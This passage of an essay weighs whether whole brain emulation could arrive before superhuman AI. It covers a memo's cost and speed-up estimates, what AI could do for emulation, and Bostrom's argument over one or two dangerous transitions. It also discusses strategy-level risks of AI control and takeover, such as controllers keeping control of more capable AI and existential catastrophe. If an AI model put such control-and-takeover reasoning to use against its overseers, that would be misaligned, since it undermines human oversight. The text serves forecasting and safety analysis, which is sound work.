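One of the machine-written appendices to the 2026 memo, the source of several cost estimates above, gives a much less alarming result. It assumes that neuroscience is responsible for about 3% of AI progress and that $100 million is about 7% of a year's worldwide spending on the relevant kinds of neuroscience. Multiplying the two gives 0.21% of a year, so spending $100 million on emulation would bring AI forward by about 18 hours, with a range from about 5 hours to four days.

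The 3% is based partly on history. The memo lists 20 major advances in neural networks, and neuroscience contributed directly to two of them: the idea of a neural network itself, which the memo dates to 1958, and a design for processing images, from 1989. Five more have a weak connection to neuroscience, and 13 have none.

Modern language models depend on the first of these. But backpropagation, which calculates how to change each connection during training, came from mathematics, and engineers developed the transformer, which nearly all language models use, to process text efficiently. Ideas have also passed from computer science to neuroscience. Computer scientists had a method for learning from delayed rewards in 1988, and nearly ten years later neuroscientists found dopamine signals that matched it.

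People who worry about partial success reply that neuroscience has contributed little to AI because it hasn't yet got very far. The memo allows for a breakthrough: it supposes a 20% chance per decade of a discovery worth five years of AI progress. That averages one year per decade, or 10% instead of 3%, and raises the result to about two and a half days.

That still assumes that a dollar spent on emulation is no more likely to produce the discovery than any other dollar in the field. If a dollar spent on a project aimed at the brain's learning rules were ten times as likely to produce it, $100 million would bring AI forward by nearly a month. By simple proportion, a $10 billion programme would bring AI forward by about eleven weeks even at 3%, and Schons expects a human emulation to cost more than that.

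The memo and the critics can therefore both be right. A small grant for emulation is very unlikely to change when superhuman AI arrives, but a programme big enough to have a real chance of producing an emulation might change it noticeably, particularly if engineers had run out of their own ideas.

### What AI could do for emulation

AI's influence on brain emulation is easier to see. Automated tracing has already removed much of the human labour from brain mapping, and some researchers expect AI to do much more. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) summarises a talk by Robert McIntyre of the company Nectome, who suggested that uploading a human might be possible within five years. He argued that transformers could learn the brain's structural patterns as they had learned those of language, and that a scan showing every synapse could take a year and cost less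 than $100 million. More than three years later, nobody has scanned even a whole mouse brain at that resolution.

At the same workshop David Dalrymple, then at Oxford, presented a plan for uploading that assumed advanced AI was ten years away. It combined images of swollen, fluorescently labelled tissue with experiments on lab-grown brain tissue, and AI would fill in the properties that the images don't show. That would help with the hardest step, turning a scan into a working model, but less of the result would come from the brain.

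Suppose that AI became good enough to do all the intellectual work. The memo argues that emulation would still take something like a year, because several of the steps depend on chemistry and biology:

- Neurons grown in dishes would still need up to three months to mature.
- Preparing the tissue of a whole human brain takes several weeks, however many machines share the work.
- Scanning destroys the brain, so a team that missed some important molecule could not go back for it. It would want to test everything on at least one complete mouse brain, which would probably add several months.

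Most of these steps have to happen in order. The memo estimates that they would take roughly six months with about $10 billion of equipment and no failures, but that more than a year is more likely. Schons also doubts that AI will speed up every step.

A superhuman AI might find a quicker scanning method, and people have already proposed some. Logan Collins of Washington University told the workshop that X-rays from a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator, might image an entire human brain in about a year on a single beam line, although getting images fine enough to trace neurons could take longer. The fastest light microscope described earlier would need thousands of years, so if Collins is even roughly right, scanning could become much faster.

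Faster scanning would not make neurons grown in dishes mature sooner, but simulation might make experiments on them unnecessary. A program can follow the individual molecules in a small part of a neuron and work out how a synapse changes. By the memo's figures, one such simulation would take about 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP and cost between $20,000 and $2 million, while a real experiment costs $30 to $100. The simulation might be worth 10 to 100 real experiments because it would record every molecule throughout, but even then real experiments are cheaper at present. That could change, because a clever AI can't make cells grow much faster but might well find a simulation method that needs a thousandth of the computing.

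Another group at the workshop proposed a method that would skip most of the biology. For about $10 million, the group would record a mouse's whole life on video and audio, train a network to reproduce its behaviour, and use a brain scan to check the result. A superhuman AI might do this very well for a person, but without the person's actual brain wiring it would produce a simulation rather than an emulation, with the same gaps as a chatbot trained on a diary.

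A year is therefore a fair estimate for methods that people can already describe, but it is too uncertain to treat as a minimum. For forecasting, it hardly matters whether the true figure is three months or three years. If superhuman AI arrived in 2030 and someone was then willing to pay for a human emulation, it could follow by 2033, well over a decade before Schons's optimistic date. The late dates in the previous section apply only if AI doesn't take over the research.

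This makes it harder for emulation to come first. AI would have to become good enough to solve the remaining problems of neuroscience while staying too weak to do most other intellectual work. That is possible, since AI abilities are uneven, but only within a fairly narrow range of AI ability.

### Paying for emulation to come first

Some people want to widen the gap on purpose. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) describes the general idea of holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up those that make people safer. (Bostrom introduced the term in a 2002 paper.) Supporters of emulation put it among the safer technologies because a copy of a decent person should share that person's values.

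Bostrom examined the proposal in *Superintelligence* (2014) and was not convinced. *Superintelligence 27*, an online guide to the relevant chapter, lists three supposed advantages of emulations and his replies.

| Supposed advantage | Bostrom's reply |
|---|---|
| People understand how human minds perform | They understand modified emulations much less well, and engineers can design AI to be understandable |
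| Emulations would inherit human values | An emulation good enough to sell might not be accurate enough for that, and humans are often not very nice |
| Takeoff would be slower, leaving more time to keep control | It might not be slower, and a slow takeoff makes it likelier that several powers compete |

The guide also gives a reason to expect an abrupt change. Most technologies progress gradually because people have to invent each improvement. Emulation would be more like picking the lock on a store of somebody else's advanced machinery, where the last small improvement in lock-picking gives access to everything at once.

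Bostrom's main objection is that a world with emulations would probably still have to go through the arrival of engineered AI later, because engineered AI can eventually become more powerful than anything based on a human brain. That world would face two dangerous transitions instead of the one it would face if engineered AI came first. Suppose that going straight to engineered AI carries a 30% chance of disaster and that the arrival of emulations carries 10%. Emulation first is then the better choice only if it cuts the risk of the later transition from 30% to below about 22%.

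It might do that. Bostrom himself gives several reasons:

- Engineered AI would be less of a shock to a world that already had large numbers of fast emulations.
- Controlling an AI is probably easier when the gap in ability between it and its controllers is smaller.
- Emulations more intelligent than people might handle the problem better.
- Whoever led in emulation might have a long enough lead to develop engineered AI without being rushed.

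He concluded that emulation probably reduces the risk from the first transition, but that the combined risk of two transitions is unclear.

For these reasons, Eth would prefer emulation to come first. The public would probably insist on copying unusually ethical people, at least at first, and the copies could spend far longer on making AI safe than anyone has so far. They could also provide much more feedback from which an AI might learn human values. He admits that the kind of market competition Hanson describes would select for profitable workers rather than ethical ones, and might tempt firms to neglect safety.

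Much of this assumes that emulations would think about a thousand times faster than people, which is far faster than the hardware described earlier could run them. A few dozen emulations at the speeds that hardware allows would be a modest addition to the people already working on AI safety.

In the online discussion of the 2011 workshop, one participant argued that fast emulated copies of researchers would give careless AI projects as many thousands of extra years of thought as careful ones. Someone replied that whoever dominated emulation would already have most of what engineered AI could offer, and so would lose little by waiting. That would be true of a single dominant project, but Hanson expected emulation to spread to competitors within about a year.

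According to *Superintelligence 27*, promoting emulation looks better to someone who is pessimistic about people learning to control AI, who worries less about neuromorphic AI and a second transition, and who expects emulation and engineered AI to arrive at about the same time. Few forecasters in 2026 expect them to arrive together, unless AI produces the emulation.

About thirty researchers met at the Foresight workshop to consider whether emulation could still come early enough to help. The Foresight Institute listed three conditions for this: superhuman AI must not be extremely close, a concerted effort must be able to speed up emulation a great deal, and the effort must not create other serious risks. An informal survey found that views on when AI would arrive varied widely, though respondents tended to take early dates seriously. Lisa Thiergart, who worked on AI alignment, said she had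 cut her estimate of the time until dangerous AI from ten years to five. One project group wanted to model the brain's non-neuronal cells and the signals that travel outside its synapses, and expected a complete model to take 50 years.

The workshop did not settle whether to pursue the strategy. Participants saw that emulations might help make AI safe and that research on them might speed up AI development. They broadly agreed that somebody should update the 2008 roadmap. They also voted on which projects to support, and the winner, a comparison of scanning methods, received $3,000.

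The memo is more definite, concluding that emulations would matter mainly if the world halted AI development long enough to build them. Otherwise engineered AI would be cheaper, easier to improve and already in use by the time they arrived. Even with a halt, according to the memo, emulations probably would not be especially trustworthy, because small errors in the chemistry of learning could leave a copy in something like permanent intoxication, and developers can inspect and test an AI far more thoroughly than a person.

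It then estimates what early funding would be worth in the event of a halt. Suppose that emulation takes *T* months from the start of the halt, that the halt has a constant chance *h* of collapsing each month, and that work done beforehand saves Δ months. The work makes a difference only if the halt would have collapsed during the months it saved, and the chance of this is about

V = h · Δ · e^(−hT)

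The value is small if the halt is very stable, because emulation would arrive anyway, and small if it is very unstable, because the halt would collapse too early. It is highest when *h* is 1/*T*. If *T* is 12 months and $100 million saves 0.3 months, the value is at most 0.9%, and the memo uses 0.3% as more realistic. It puts the chance of a world that both halts AI and has a real use for emulations at 1%, and assumes that having them in time would then cut the risk of an existential catastrophe by ten percentage points. Multiplying the 0.3%, the 1% and the ten percentage points gives a reduction in risk of about three in a million.

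All of these inputs are guesses, and the saving of 0.3 months is especially doubtful. It assumes that superhuman AI would do the neuroscience during the halt, making most earlier work obsolete. If governments stopped AI before it became that capable, human researchers would need decades to finish the work, and having already built a strong brain emulation field would be far more useful. The halt would also have to last for those decades.
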